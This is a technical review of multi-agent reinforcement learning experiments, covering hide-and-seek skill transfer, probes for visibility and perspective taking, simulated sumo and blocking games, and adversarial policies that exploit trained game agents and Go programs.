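The improvement on the memory tasks is harder to interpret. Later strategies may have required the agents to remember more about where ramps and boxes were. But agents from later phases had also trained for much longer, and the extra practice at finding their way around might explain the improvement on its own. Training other agents for just as long in an arena without movable objects would help separate these explanations.

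The researchers also tested the agents zero-shot, with no further training, in hide-and-seek games with more hiders, ramps and boxes than in training. This avoids the complications of fine-tuning, because the network keeps its final layer and its goal. But for the same reason, these tests only examine whether the agents' behaviour persists in more crowded arenas, not whether they can use a barricade for any other purpose.

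### Were the skills entangled?

Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike but that it was unclear whether their knowledge was organised the way a human's is. The team attributed the mixed results to the agents' skills being entangled, which made them hard to fine-tune. The same parameters might help a hider both decide where to put a box and predict whether a seeker is about to arrive. Adjusting them for a task without seekers could then damage the hider's ability to place boxes.

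The team conjectured that the agents could reuse features, meaning internal descriptions of the scene such as the distance to a box, but not skills such as closing off an area. The results from the different phases fit this well, because agents from the running-and-chasing phase already had useful features but had not yet learned to build.

The difficulty of fine-tuning a skill can't explain why the hide-and-seek agents did no better than the explorers on Object Counting, because that task requires no actions. If the game had taught them better features for tracking objects in general, we would expect them to have an advantage on this task. Perhaps the simplest explanation is that hide-and-seek gives agents little reason to count boxes behind a wall.

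Object Counting was the only task that examined a frozen representation. On the other four, fine-tuning could change every layer, so the final performance reflects both what the network had learned before and what it learned during the test. Object Counting tested memory for boxes, but not whether the network distinguished a blocked doorway from an open one. The researchers could have tested that by training a classifier on the same frozen memory.

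None of the five tests measured entanglement directly, but work on much simpler networks shows that it is at least a realistic possibility. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that each produce a single image, such as a skull. Some were evolved in Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary process, and others were trained with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks. Both kinds produced the same images, but the evolved networks were much more orderly inside, while the trained ones had what they call a fractured entangled representation.

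Two hiders could likewise build equally good forts with very different networks, and only one of those networks might be easy to retrain. But the hide-and-seek agents trained in varied arenas, so they had to cope with new arrangements, unlike a network that draws one skull. That may have forced them to learn something more orderly.

*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes a way to steer gradient descent towards more orderly representations. A similar method could test the conjecture in hide-and-seek. If the resulting agents played no better than the originals but learned Shelter Construction faster, entanglement would be a much more convincing explanation.

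### Other reasons for weak transfer

The new final layers could have caused some of the trouble. Even if a hider's network contained everything needed to build a shelter, the agent would have started the task by acting almost at random, and training on those early actions could have changed the earlier layers. The actions were the same as in hide-and-seek, so the researchers could have kept the old final layer and compared the results. They could also have trained only the new layer at first. If training that layer alone had quickly produced good shelters, the network must already have contained the skill in a usable form.

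Another possible problem is that Shelter Construction changed both the goal and the situation. It had no seekers, and a hider may only start building when it expects seekers. To find out which change matters, an experimenter could make the changes one at a time, first replacing the hiders' teammates with a cylinder that the seekers must not see, then removing the seekers, and finally switching to the new reward.

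The differences were also small, and Baker and colleagues used only three random seeds per condition, or six for Construction from Blueprint. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run. If two methods are equally good, all three runs of the first will still outperform all three of the second one time in 20. Across five tasks, the chance of this happening at least once is 23%. Gains on three tasks are unlikely to be entirely due to luck, but I would not conclude much from slightly slower learning on Shelter Construction.

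Perhaps the most important alternative explanation is that the agents had reusable skills and lost them during fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this kind of loss with a simulated robot arm that had to complete four steps in order: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall. The robot had already learned the last two steps but forgot them while practising the first two, and ordinary fine-tuning did practically no better than training from scratch.

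Anyone who looked only at that result might have concluded that the robot's earlier training was useless. But when Wołczyk and colleagues protected the old skills, the robot completed all four steps 80% of the time. Their most successful method on this task stored situations from the earlier training and added a penalty to the training objective:

E_{s∼B} [ KL( π\*(s) ‖ π(s) ) ]

B is the store of situations, π\* is the old policy and π is the current one. KL measures how much their action probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. E is the average over B. The penalty discourages the robot from changing what it does in familiar situations while it learns to deal with new ones.

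Something similar could have happened in Shelter Construction. At the start of fine-tuning, the agent mostly sees boxes scattered around the arena. By the time it has built a shelter with one gap left, it may have forgotten how to close gaps. Repeating the test with the penalty and the old final layer in place would show whether this happened.

Forgetting and entanglement overlap, because a network forgets when learning one thing changes parameters it needs for another. But they suggest different remedies. If protecting the old behaviour is enough to produce strong transfer, the agents already had a usable skill. Otherwise, the skill was probably too specific to hide-and-seek or too entangled with the rest of the game.

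### Later attempts

OpenAI released the tasks, but nobody seems to have rerun all five with more seeds and protection against forgetting. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, repeated the game itself with agents that could fly. They rewarded hiders for closing doors and windows and made the arena harder in stages. The hiders learned to build shelters after about 2.3 million steps, which Kamal and colleagues compare with 25 million steps in the original. However, the 25 million figure counts whole games, not steps, and the added reward also makes the two experiments hard to compare.

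*Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) used a harder version of Lock and Return with several agents and boxes. With two of each, agents that practised on randomly chosen starting positions and goals succeeded less than 1% of the time. Agents that began with easy problems and practised on a gradually expanding set succeeded 97% of the time, without any training on hide-and-seek. This suggests that much of the difficulty is finding the reward. Earlier training may therefore help on such tasks by making agents more likely to reach the reward by chance, even if it teaches them nothing about remembering places.

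Other researchers have designed self-play so that the skills agents learn are easier to reuse. *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021) trained two simulated robot arms called Alice and Bob. Alice rearranges objects on a table, and Bob has to produce the same arrangement from the same starting point. Alice gets more reward when Bob fails, so the problems get harder as Bob improves. When Bob fails, it also learns by imitating what Alice did.

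Bob could then stack blocks and set a table without having been trained on those tasks. When Plappert and colleagues trained Bob without the imitation, it failed every test in their comparison. Agents trained directly on a mixture of the block tasks, with no curriculum, also failed.

Bob has a large advantage over the hide-and-seek agents because it receives the desired arrangement as an input. For Bob, a new task is another arrangement, which it can attempt without a new final layer or reward. The same approach would suit Construction from Blueprint, which specifies where the boxes go. It would help less with Shelter Construction, because someone would first have to work out which arrangement protects the cylinder, and that step requires an idea of blocking.

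Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, instead split the agent into two policies. In one of their games, four-legged robots try to push each other out of an arena. The high-level policy observes the whole game and picks one of five skills every ten steps, and the low-level policy turns that skill into movements. To keep the skills distinct, the researchers trained another network to guess the current skill from the robot's body and rewarded the low-level policy when the guess was good. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct skill. It is about −0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and −1.6 for a probability of 0.2, which is chance level with five skills.

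After training, Rho and colleagues replaced the high-level policy with a person at a keyboard. Five people, including two of the study's authors, used the frozen skills to steer the robot through a maze and push a cube, tasks it had not trained on. They also steered a humanoid robot, trained on boxing, through a maze. The average success rate was at least 84% on each task, even though the tests ran in a different physics simulator.

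This is much clearer evidence of reuse than OpenAI obtained, but the robots reused only ways of moving. The low-level policy receives information only about the robot's own body, so it cannot represent whether the robot is in an opponent's way. Any such knowledge would have to be in the high-level policy, which the researchers removed. On the new tasks, people decided when to turn or push. To test whether the robot had learned a reusable concept of blocking, the researchers would have to keep the high-level policy and give it a new task in which blocking helps.

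## Hiding and visibility in Visual Hide and Seek and Cache

Baker and colleagues rewarded their hiders for being out of sight but never checked whether the hiders' networks encoded being seen. Such a check has to separate being seen by a seeker from seeing one, and the two usually occur together. A wall between a hider and a seeker blocks both views, and when they meet face to face, each sees the other. Only a few situations separate the two, such as when a hider sees a seeker whose back is turned or a seeker approaches a hider from behind. An agent that represents being seen should treat these situations differently from one that only notices seekers.

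Three experiments from 2019 tested for this kind of knowledge. Two examined the networks of agents that hide, and the third used a task borrowed from research on chimpanzees.

### Prey with a narrow view

In *Visual Hide and Seek*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated prey animal to evade a predator in a square arena with obstacles. The prey, or hider, receives a first-person image covering 120 degrees, so two thirds of its surroundings are always out of view. It can move forward or backward, turn left or right, or stand still. Its network has no memory, so it chooses each action from the current image alone.

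In Visual Hide and Seek, only the hider learns, while the seeker follows fixed rules. The seeker heads for the hider if it's visible, and otherwise for the place where the hider was last seen. If the hider isn't there, the seeker patrols a series of waypoints. There is therefore no autocurriculum, and whatever the hider learns is a response to this one opponent.

The hider gains 0.001 for every step it survives and loses 1 when the seeker touches it. A game lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a hider that is never caught scores 1, and one caught halfway through scores −0.5. Unlike in OpenAI's game, the hider gets no reward for being out of sight, and it never needs to hide if it runs well enough. So the basic version of the game tests whether an agent learns about visibility when visibility doesn't directly affect the reward.

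Chen and colleagues also trained six variants of the hider from scratch. One was slower than the basic hider, and another could accelerate to higher speeds. A third faced a seeker that searched at random, and a fourth faced the same seeker on maps with randomly placed obstacles. The last two received an extra 0.001 for each step out of the seeker's sight and lost 0.001 for each step in sight, and one of these two was also fast.

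### Seeing the seeker and being seen

Chen and colleagues fitted two linear probes to activations from the middle of each trained network. One predicted whether the hider could see the seeker, and the other whether the seeker could see the hider. They did the same with untrained networks for comparison, and those scores are in brackets below.

| Hider | Average steps survived | Probe: hider sees seeker | Probe: seeker sees hider | Gain over untrained, being seen |
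|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 500 | 91% (77%) | 75% (64%) | 11 points |
| Faster | 526 | 90% (73%) | 78% (60%) | 18 |
| Slower | 73 | 84% (78%) | 81% (69%) | 12 |
| Random seeker | 277 | 96% (78%) | 95% (65%) | 30 |
| Random seeker and maps | 291 | 96% (79%) | 95% (71%) | 24 |
| Visibility reward | 236 | 96% (78%) | 95% (66%) | 29 |
| Visibility reward, faster | 406 | 78% (72%) | 63% (60%) | 3 |

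Training clearly added information that correlates with being seen, in some cases a lot of it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the hider learns to recognise its own visibility. They labelled and probed separately for whether the hider sees the seeker and whether the seeker sees the hider, but they didn't report how well the second probe does on images where the two answers differ. Without that result, their conclusion is hard to assess.

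Suppose that in 1,000 images the hider and seeker see each other in 480 and neither sees the other in 460. In 40 the hider sees the seeker's back, and in 20 the seeker sees the hider's back. A probe that only detected the seeker would be right in 940 images, or 94%, about whether the hider was seen. The probes for the three best hiders score about 94%, and for each hider the scores for being seen and for seeing the seeker are within two points of each other. The random seeker also runs straight at the hider once it spots it, so a hider that has this seeker in view will often be looking at the seeker's front.

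Labels already existed for scoring a probe only on images that contain the seeker. The probe would then have to distinguish the seeker's front from its back, and detecting the seeker's presence would no longer help.

The low scores are ambiguous too. No network can determine from a single image whether a seeker is behind the camera. The basic hider usually turned its back on the seeker and ran, so it spent much of its time in view of a seeker it couldn't see. If its probe used images from its own games, as the differing scores of the untrained networks suggest, its 75% score may reflect where the hider was looking more than what its network had learned.

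Of all the hiders, the fast hider with the visibility reward behaved in the way that most clearly separated seeing the seeker from being seen by it. It approached the seeker from behind and watched it from there, and it was the most likely to move from a position where neither agent saw the other to one where only the hider did. Yet the probe for being seen scored barely better on this hider than on an untrained network. Perhaps its games contained more images in which only one agent saw the other, so the probe could no longer rely on detecting the seeker. But that doesn't explain why the probe for the seeker itself also scored lowest on this hider. The network may have encoded visibility in a way that a linear probe misses, or the hider may have relied on a routine that didn't require it to work out what the seeker could see.

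### Do weaker hiders learn more?

Chen and colleagues argue that a moderate disadvantage makes an agent learn richer representations, because a strong hider can survive on quick reactions alone. They plotted survival against the probe score for being seen and fitted a parabola, which peaks in the middle. But the plot has only seven points, each from a single trained policy.

Slowing the hider, the most direct handicap, gives the idea little support. Halving its speed raised the score from 75% to 81%, but the untrained network's score rose almost as much, so the gain from training rose only from 11 points to 12. Making the hider faster raised the gain to 18 points. It is also unclear how evenly matched the basic agents were, since Chen and colleagues describe their speeds as similar but list 2 units per second for the hider and 1.5 for the seeker.

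The largest gains came from random seekers, random maps and the visibility reward, none of which weakens the hider's own abilities. The visibility reward gives the hider the concept of visibility directly. Random seekers and maps probably help because they give the hider a reason to watch the seeker. On a fixed map with a predictable patrol, it can learn a safe route and pay the seeker little attention. This explanation would fit OpenAI's hide-and-seek results, where more varied games led to more strategies.

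Slowness changed the hider's behaviour. Compared with an untrained hider, the slow hider spent much more time in places where neither agent could see the other and an obstacle stood in front of it. It seems to have learned to use cover without any reward for being out of sight. It still wasn't very good at hiding. It survived 73 steps on average, compared with 46 for an untrained hider, and escaped in only about 1% of games.

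### Hiding a tomato

Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*, had agents hide objects instead of themselves. They call the game Cache, after the way young ravens hide things. It takes place in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms, and the object is a loaf of bread, a cup, a knife, a plunger or a tomato. The designers divided each game into five stages, each with its own actions, and trained four of them with rewards of their own:

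1. Exploration: the hider moves around the room for up to 200 steps, opens cupboards and drawers, and builds a map.
2. Perspective simulation: it uses the map to choose where to stand when it hides the object.
3. Hiding: it picks one of 49 squares in its current view and decides whether the object should go on top of, inside or behind something.
4. Manipulation: it moves the object there step by step.
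5. Seeking: the seeker has 500 steps to find the object.

In the second stage, the hider considers ten places to stand and three ways of hiding the object from each. For each of these 30 options it simulates 50 searches by an imagined seeker. If μ_i is the average length of the searches for place i, the hider chooses that place with probability

P(i) = e^(0.04 μ_i) / Σ_j e^(0.04 μ_j)

A place where the search takes 50 steps longer is therefore e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be chosen.

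Weihs and colleagues built this stage in because they saw little evidence that ordinary recurrent networks could learn such reasoning by themselves. The imagined seeker learns to copy the real seeker's choices, and also learns from the simulator's record of whether the real seeker could have seen the object at each step. The Cache hider therefore predicts what a seeker will see using a component that its designers added and trained on the correct answers.

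Cache's design also built in much of the hider's handling of containment. The hider has separate commands for placing an object "inside" or "behind" something, and the manipulation stage gives an extra point for getting the relation right. For the first 5,000 episodes, another training term kept the hider from always putting objects on top of something, which was easier.

Cache also defines "behind" by the hider's own view. An object counts as behind another if the hider, from where it is standing, could see it only with the other things in the room removed. A cup behind a television qualifies even if it is in plain view from the sofa. The hider learns whether a hiding place is good only from the simulated searches and the real seeker's success.

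The trained hider played fairly well. In rooms where it had trained, human seekers found 77% of its objects, compared with 80% of those that other people had hidden. In new rooms, they found 90% of the agent's objects.

### Containment, permanence and free space

Weihs and colleagues then fitted linear probes to the agent's recurrent network, using tests loosely modelled on experiments with infants and children. They compared this network with an untrained one of the same design and with an agent trained only to find objects. Other baselines used networks trained to classify images, or joined the features of four successive images as a crude form of memory.

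| What the probe had to predict | Cache agent | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an object is inside or behind another | 71.5% | 63.4% |
| Where an object is as it passes out of sight behind some books | 64% | 59.6% |
| Which of two successive views has more free space | 84.9% | nearly as good |

In the first test, an object has to travel further to get behind a box than into it, so a probe could succeed by using how far the agent had moved the object. Weihs and colleagues therefore also tested a probe that received only the number of forward movements, and the probe using the Cache agent's features did better. The free-space result is weaker evidence of memory, because joining the features of successive images works almost as well. As the researchers point out, one can estimate the free space in each image and compare the estimates.

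To test object permanence, the researchers waited until the seeker had found the object, turned the seeker away, deleted the object and let the seeker take four more steps. A probe could still predict whether the seeker had seen the object before turning. A seeker that had seen the object was also more likely to turn back than one that hadn't, by 0.08 in log-odds. If a seeker that had never seen the object turned back half the time, one that had seen it would do so about 52% of the time. The effect is statistically significant but tiny. This is the only one of these tests that connects the network's memory to the agent's behavior.

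All of this would be as useful for tidying a kitchen as for hiding objects. The features that the agent extracts from single images are also good general visual features, not specific to hiding, and they transferred to photographs of real places. A classifier using them named the correct type of scene, out of 397 types, 19.6% of the time, compared with 9.2% for the best of the other networks trained in the simulator and 41.1% for one trained on 1.28 million labelled photographs.

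None of the probes was trained to predict whether the seeker could see the object. Such a probe would have been easy to add, because Weihs and colleagues had already counted the positions in the room from which any part of the object was visible, and used this count to sort hiding places into easy and hard. They could have trained a probe to predict the count from the hider's network just after the hider put the object down.

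It is also unclear how much the competition contributed. The game-playing agent was also trained to predict the next image and to guess which action had led from one image to another, and the researchers found this critical for learning good visual features. The agent trained only to find objects had no such exercises, couldn't move objects and trained for 150,000 episodes instead of 4.5 million. Any of these differences could explain its lower scores. A better baseline would have kept all three the same and removed only the opponent.

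### Food that a rival can see

Brian Hare and colleagues reported in 2000 that subordinate chimpanzees take advantage of what a dominant rival cannot see. The researchers placed food between two facing cages, and the subordinate obtained more food when one of the pieces was visible only to it. Aru and Vicente (2018), in *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, argued that this kind of contest suits reinforcement learning because obtaining food is a clear goal to optimise.

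*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2019) tests perspective taking with a game on a small grid, in which a subordinate agent learns while a dominant one stands still. The subordinate gains 1,000 points for eating food the dominant cannot see, loses 1,000 for eating food the dominant can see, and loses 0.1 for each step. The best agent took the food in 93.4% of the layouts where it should have and left it alone in 99.3% of those where it shouldn't have.

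This task separates what an agent sees from what its rival sees better than *Visual Hide and Seek* does, because the subordinate can see the food whether or not the dominant can. Noticing the food or the rival isn't enough to solve the task. Labash and colleagues also trained linear probes on each layer of the networks. In three of their four types of agent, the probes reliably decoded whether the dominant saw the food.

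But the problem is much simpler than the one the chimpanzees faced. There are no obstacles, and the dominant sees everything in the half of the grid in front of it. If the dominant faces north, the agent only has to check whether the food is south of the dominant. The network also receives the dominant's orientation directly as an input. An agent could learn this rule without understanding that a wall can block a line of sight.

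The final test used the same 26,400 possible starting layouts as training, so the agent did not have to apply what it knew to anything new. It trained for 20 million steps in games of at most 100 steps, so it played at least 200,000 games and met each layout more than seven times on average. Children and chimpanzees pass such tests without training on them. Labash and colleagues acknowledge this and call their agents' ability "level 0" perspective taking, below level 1, where psychologists place knowing what another can see.

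They also found that the best input for working out what another agent sees differed from the best input for acting on it. When a network only had to classify whether the dominant agent could see the food, a map with fixed compass directions worked much better than a view centred on the agent. When the agents had to learn by trial and error to fetch the food, only those whose view and movements were both relative to their own position and heading did well. With that combination, an agent that sees food straight ahead only has to move forward.

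### Later tests

*Standoff* (2024), by Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, is a harder version of the feeding contest. Two treats of different sizes go into two of five boxes and may then change places. The opponent chooses first and watches the boxes, but a screen sometimes blocks its view, so it may not know about a treat or may look in the wrong box. The network has to pick the box with the best treat that the opponent will leave. It learns from correct answers rather than rewards.

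The network reached at least 97% accuracy on the kinds of trial it had trained on. When it had trained only against opponents that had seen everything, it did badly against opponents that had missed something. Michelson and colleagues suspect that it learned "shallow mechanical patterns". They are probably right, but this training required nothing more. An opponent that has seen everything always takes the larger treat, so a network can score perfectly by choosing the smaller one whenever there is an opponent.

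In *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda wrote a program that solves the task with separate modules, such as one that locates the treats and one that determines when the opponent's view is blocked. They then replaced individual modules with small networks trained to do the same job. The module for the opponent's view generalised worst. With that module learned from simpler trials, the program got only 40–52% of the hardest new trials right, compared with 20% for guessing. When the learned module was instead the one that locates the treats in the player's own view, the program stayed almost perfect.

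The researchers made the modules for self and opponent share parameters so that an agent could use its own experience of seeing to understand what others see. This didn't reliably help. One likely reason is that nothing ever blocked the agent's own view, so it had no experience of missing an event. Blocking its view at random during training improved the module that locates treats but didn't consistently improve the others.

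An agent can also be trained directly to predict what its opponent sees. *Latent Emission-Augmented Perspective-Taking (LEAPT) for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an earlier robot hider that does this, then plans a path to avoid the seeker. Like Cache, such a robot can provide evidence that predicting another's view is useful for hiding, but not that an agent learns to do so by hiding.

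*Beyond Recognition* (2025) tested models that learn from images and text with questions about the same scenes at three levels of difficulty, and found that a model can recognise which way a figure is facing and still be wrong about what the figure sees. *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (2026) responds to similar failures by explicitly calculating what an agent can perceive before inferring what it believes. So even if the probes in *Visual Hide and Seek* had distinguished a seeker's front from its back, the hiders might still have been unable to tell whether a pillar blocked the seeker's view.

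## Physical blocking in simulated sumo and goal-line games

Forts hide and block at the same time, which makes it hard to study blocking alone. Wrestling and goalkeeping games separate the two better. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) describes such games, built at OpenAI. Each agent always receives its opponent's position and joint angles, so a body can block but can't hide anything.

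### Three games and a temporary reward

The players are simulated robots, either humanoids with 17 motorised joints or four-legged "ants" with eight. They learn by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. They receive a reward at the end of each game for the result and, early in training, another reward at every step.

| Game | Final reward | Main terms of the temporary reward |
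|---|---|---|
| Sumo: knock the opponent down or push it out of the ring | +1,000 for a win, −1,000 for a loss or draw | Standing and staying near the centre |
| Kick and Defend: a penalty shoot-out | +1,000 or −1,000; a successful keeper gets 500 more for touching the ball and 500 more for still standing | Kicker: moving towards the ball and getting it near the goal. Keeper: standing in front of the goal with the ball far from it |
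| You Shall Not Pass: a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line | Runner: +1,000 or −1,000. Blocker: +1,000 if it stops the runner and is standing, 0 if it stops the runner but has fallen, −1,000 if the runner gets through | Runner: standing and moving forward. Blocker: standing with the runner far from the line |

The temporary reward is there because a humanoid that moves at random falls over within a few steps and almost never wins. Bansal and colleagues phased it out with a factor α that falls steadily from 1 to 0:

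r_t = α s_t + (1 − α) R (the second term only at the last step)

Here s_t is the temporary reward and R is the final reward. Halfway through the phase-out, a standing blocker whose runner is six units from the line gets about 0.5 × (5 + 6) = 5.5 points per step, ignoring small penalties for effort and impact. Stopping the runner adds 500 points at the end. After roughly the first 10–15% of training, agents are rewarded only for the result.

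Bansal and colleagues point out that no term in the temporary reward describes the complex behaviours that emerged. This is true of ducking and head-butting, but less true of blocking. The blocker's temporary reward rises with the runner's distance from the line, and the keeper earns extra for touching the ball. The designers therefore rewarded the result of blocking directly, and the agents had to learn the movements that produce it.

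The temporary reward didn't teach them this on its own. When agents kept receiving it throughout training in addition to the final reward, the wrestlers learned only to stand and move to the centre of the ring, and the goalkeepers learned to stay upright but not to defend. These agents lost clearly to agents for which the temporary reward had been phased out.

### Raised arms, charges and a fighting stance

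In You Shall Not Pass, the humanoid blocker learned to raise a hand to stop the runner, and the runner eventually learned to duck under it. Goalkeepers moved in response to the kicker and used their arms and legs to block the ball. In a fourth game, where each ant tries to reach the opposite side first, the ants blocked and toppled each other.

Humanoid wrestlers developed a stable stance and learned to knock opponents over with their heads. In another training run, one wrestler learned to charge, while its opponent stood at the edge of the ring and stepped aside at the last moment.

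Bansal and colleagues describe these behaviours from videos and don't count how often they occurred. Different random seeds also produced different behaviours, so the list combines skills that several agents learned, and perhaps no single agent had them all.

### Wrestlers in the wind

To test whether a skill carried over, Bansal and colleagues placed a trained humanoid wrestler alone in the ring and pushed it with simulated wind, which it had never encountered in training. For comparison, they also pushed a humanoid that had the same type of network but had only learned to walk.

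The first 50 steps of each episode were calm. After that, a new gust struck every 50 steps and lost a tenth of its remaining force at each step, so it halved in about seven steps. An episode ended when the robot fell or left the ring, or after 500 steps. The table gives averages over 200 episodes.

| Initial force of each gust | Wrestler: steps before falling | Walker: steps before falling |
|---|---|---|
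| 200 | 372 | 179 |
| 300 | 327 | 139 |
| 400 | 247 | 116 |
| 500 | 181 | 103 |
| 600 | 123 | 95 |

The walkers lasted an average of 129 steps beyond the calm period in the weakest wind and 45 in the strongest, although *Competitive Self Play*, OpenAI's post about the experiment, says they fell over immediately. The wrestlers lasted 322 and 73 steps, so their advantage was much larger in weak wind than in strong wind. The 500-step limit probably reduced the measured advantage in weak wind, because many wrestlers may still have been standing at the end.

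The wrestlers clearly reused something they had learned, but the comparison doesn't show that they needed opponents to learn it. The walker had trained to move forward, and a humanoid in mid-stride is easier to topple than one standing with its feet apart. A fairer comparison would have been a humanoid that had trained alone to stand still while being pushed at random. If the wrestler had outlasted that humanoid too, competition would explain the result better than practice at standing.

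Bansal and colleagues set all the wrestler's inputs about the missing opponent to zero, including the opponent's relative position. A relative position of zero would normally mean that the opponent was in the same place as the wrestler. The wrestler may therefore have been bracing against an opponent that wasn't there, which would make the situation less new to it than it seems.

In either case, the wrestler reused its bracing skill. Nobody was trying to get past it, so the wind experiment didn't test whether the wrestler could use blocking for a new purpose.

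### A blocker that lies down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues looked for opponents that could beat the trained agents OpenAI had released. They froze one player's network and trained a new opponent, called an adversary, solely to beat that player. Because the frozen player no longer learned, it was effectively part of the adversary's environment, so the adversary could be trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the original players.

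In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games against the runner, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, never standing up or touching the runner, and the runner fell over by itself.

Under the original rules, a blocker on the ground gets no points for stopping the runner, so the normal blocker had a reason to stay on its feet. That may be why the runner had little experience of opponents that twist about on the floor. Gleave and colleagues counted any failure by the runner to cross the line as a win for the blocker, so their adversary did not need to stay standing to win.

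To find out how the adversary won, the researchers hid it from the runner. They replaced the adversary's position in the runner's input with a fixed value typical of the start of a game, and changed nothing else.

| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Opponent hidden | 78% | 1% |

A runner that can't see the adversary runs past it almost every time, so the adversary won through what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020), a plain-language account of the work, compares the result to rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats the normal runner, the runner that can't see its opponent beats the adversary, and the normal runner does better against a normal blocker than the runner that can't see its opponent.

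The runner lost because of the particular positions that the adversary had found by trial and error, not just because the adversary was unfamiliar. The researchers also tested an opponent that moved at random and one that lay limp on the floor, and each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass.

In sumo, a wrestler that falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of bouts, less often than normal opponents did.

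Adversaries also did much worse against ants than against humanoid wrestlers. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a player is easier to mislead when more of its input describes the opponent's body, and an ant's joint positions take up 15 numbers to a humanoid's 24. But an ant has four legs and is harder to knock over, which could also explain the difference.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, used a simple pushing game to provide better evidence for the suggestion. They found no successful adversary at first. They then gave the players a channel of 50 meaningless signals, which enlarged the input without changing how anything moved, and adversaries began to succeed.

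### Inside the runner's network

Gleave and colleagues next examined the players' activations. They recorded 128 numbers from each victim's policy network over 20,000 steps against a normal opponent and fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes where these lists of numbers usually lie:

p(g) = w_1 N(g; μ_1, Σ_1) + … + w_20 N(g; μ_20, Σ_20)

Here g is one list of activations, each N is a bell-shaped distribution with centre μ and spread Σ, and the weights w add up to 1. A low p(g) means the network is in a state it rarely enters in normal games. The adversaries produced less probable activations than any other opponents. In a two-dimensional map of one penalty kicker's activations, those from games against the adversary were clearly separate from the normal ones and more scattered.

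This confirms that the adversaries push the networks into unusual states, but not that those states cause the falls. Opponents that moved at random produced activations almost as improbable, and the runner beat them nearly every time. The model also measures only how unusual a state is, so we can't use it to determine whether the network is treating a harmless body as an obstacle or has lost control of its legs.

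Hiding the opponent gives stronger causal evidence, because it changes one part of the input and the runner recovers. An equivalent test inside the network would shift the activations back towards their normal range while the adversary is still in view. If the runner then kept its balance, we would know that the change in activations helped cause its falls, and could look for which part of the change was responsible.

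### The runner's weakness and the blocker's skill

There is some evidence that the runner didn't understand blocking, but not enough to conclude that none of these agents did. The runner fell over when its opponent writhed harmlessly on the ground, which wouldn't have happened if it had reliably worked out whether a body was in its path and responded only to that. Its reaction depended on the opponent being in a familiar kind of posture. It may still have represented obstruction in normal games, using a signal that failed on strange postures.

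The experiment didn't test the original blocker in this way. The adversary was a new network, so its odd strategy isn't evidence of what the original blocker had learned. When the runner couldn't see its opponent, it ran well against the adversary, but the original blocker still stopped it 78% of the time, so the original blocker must have been physically getting in the way.

That is good evidence that the blocker learned to block, but not that it learned a concept of blocking it could use elsewhere. We could test for such a concept by giving it runners that crawl or take a wide detour, or by replacing the runner with a rolling ball, as in the later XLand games, where agents had to stop a ball with their bodies. A blocker that had only learned to meet a running humanoid with a raised arm would probably fail these tests.

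The score in You Shall Not Pass is also a poor measure of blocking, since the adversary won most often even though it blocked the least. Recording contacts and the runner's path would show whether an opponent obstructs the runner or confuses it.

### Retraining the runner

Training the runner against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to deal with the normal blocker. Training against an equal mix of the two opponents worked better. The runner still resisted the adversary, and the normal blocker's win rate rose only to 57%.

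But when Gleave and colleagues trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, these won at least as often as the first adversary had. They used a different method, lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave takes this as a sign of real improvement, since confusing the runner no longer seemed to be enough. Retraining the runner also pushed its opponents towards physical obstruction, which the game was meant to reward.

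Bansal and colleagues had already noticed that agents became too closely adapted to familiar opponents, and they proposed training several policies together to counter this. Humanoid wrestlers from a pool of three did significantly better than those trained without a pool, though ants did not. Czempin and Gleave tried much larger pools in two simple games. In laser tag, with pools of up to 80, adversaries generally needed more training to beat agents that had faced more opponents. In the pushing game, using more than two opponents brought no significant further benefit. Every opponent trains for as long as the agent itself, so a pool of 80 takes 81 times as much training as the agent alone.

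### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

The most thorough test of repeated retraining comes from Go. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retrained KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, to resist opponents that beat it by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. After nine rounds, it beat nearly all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program, then won 81% of games, again by capturing a ring. Amateurs easily learn to avoid this trap. Changing the type of network didn't help either, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause.

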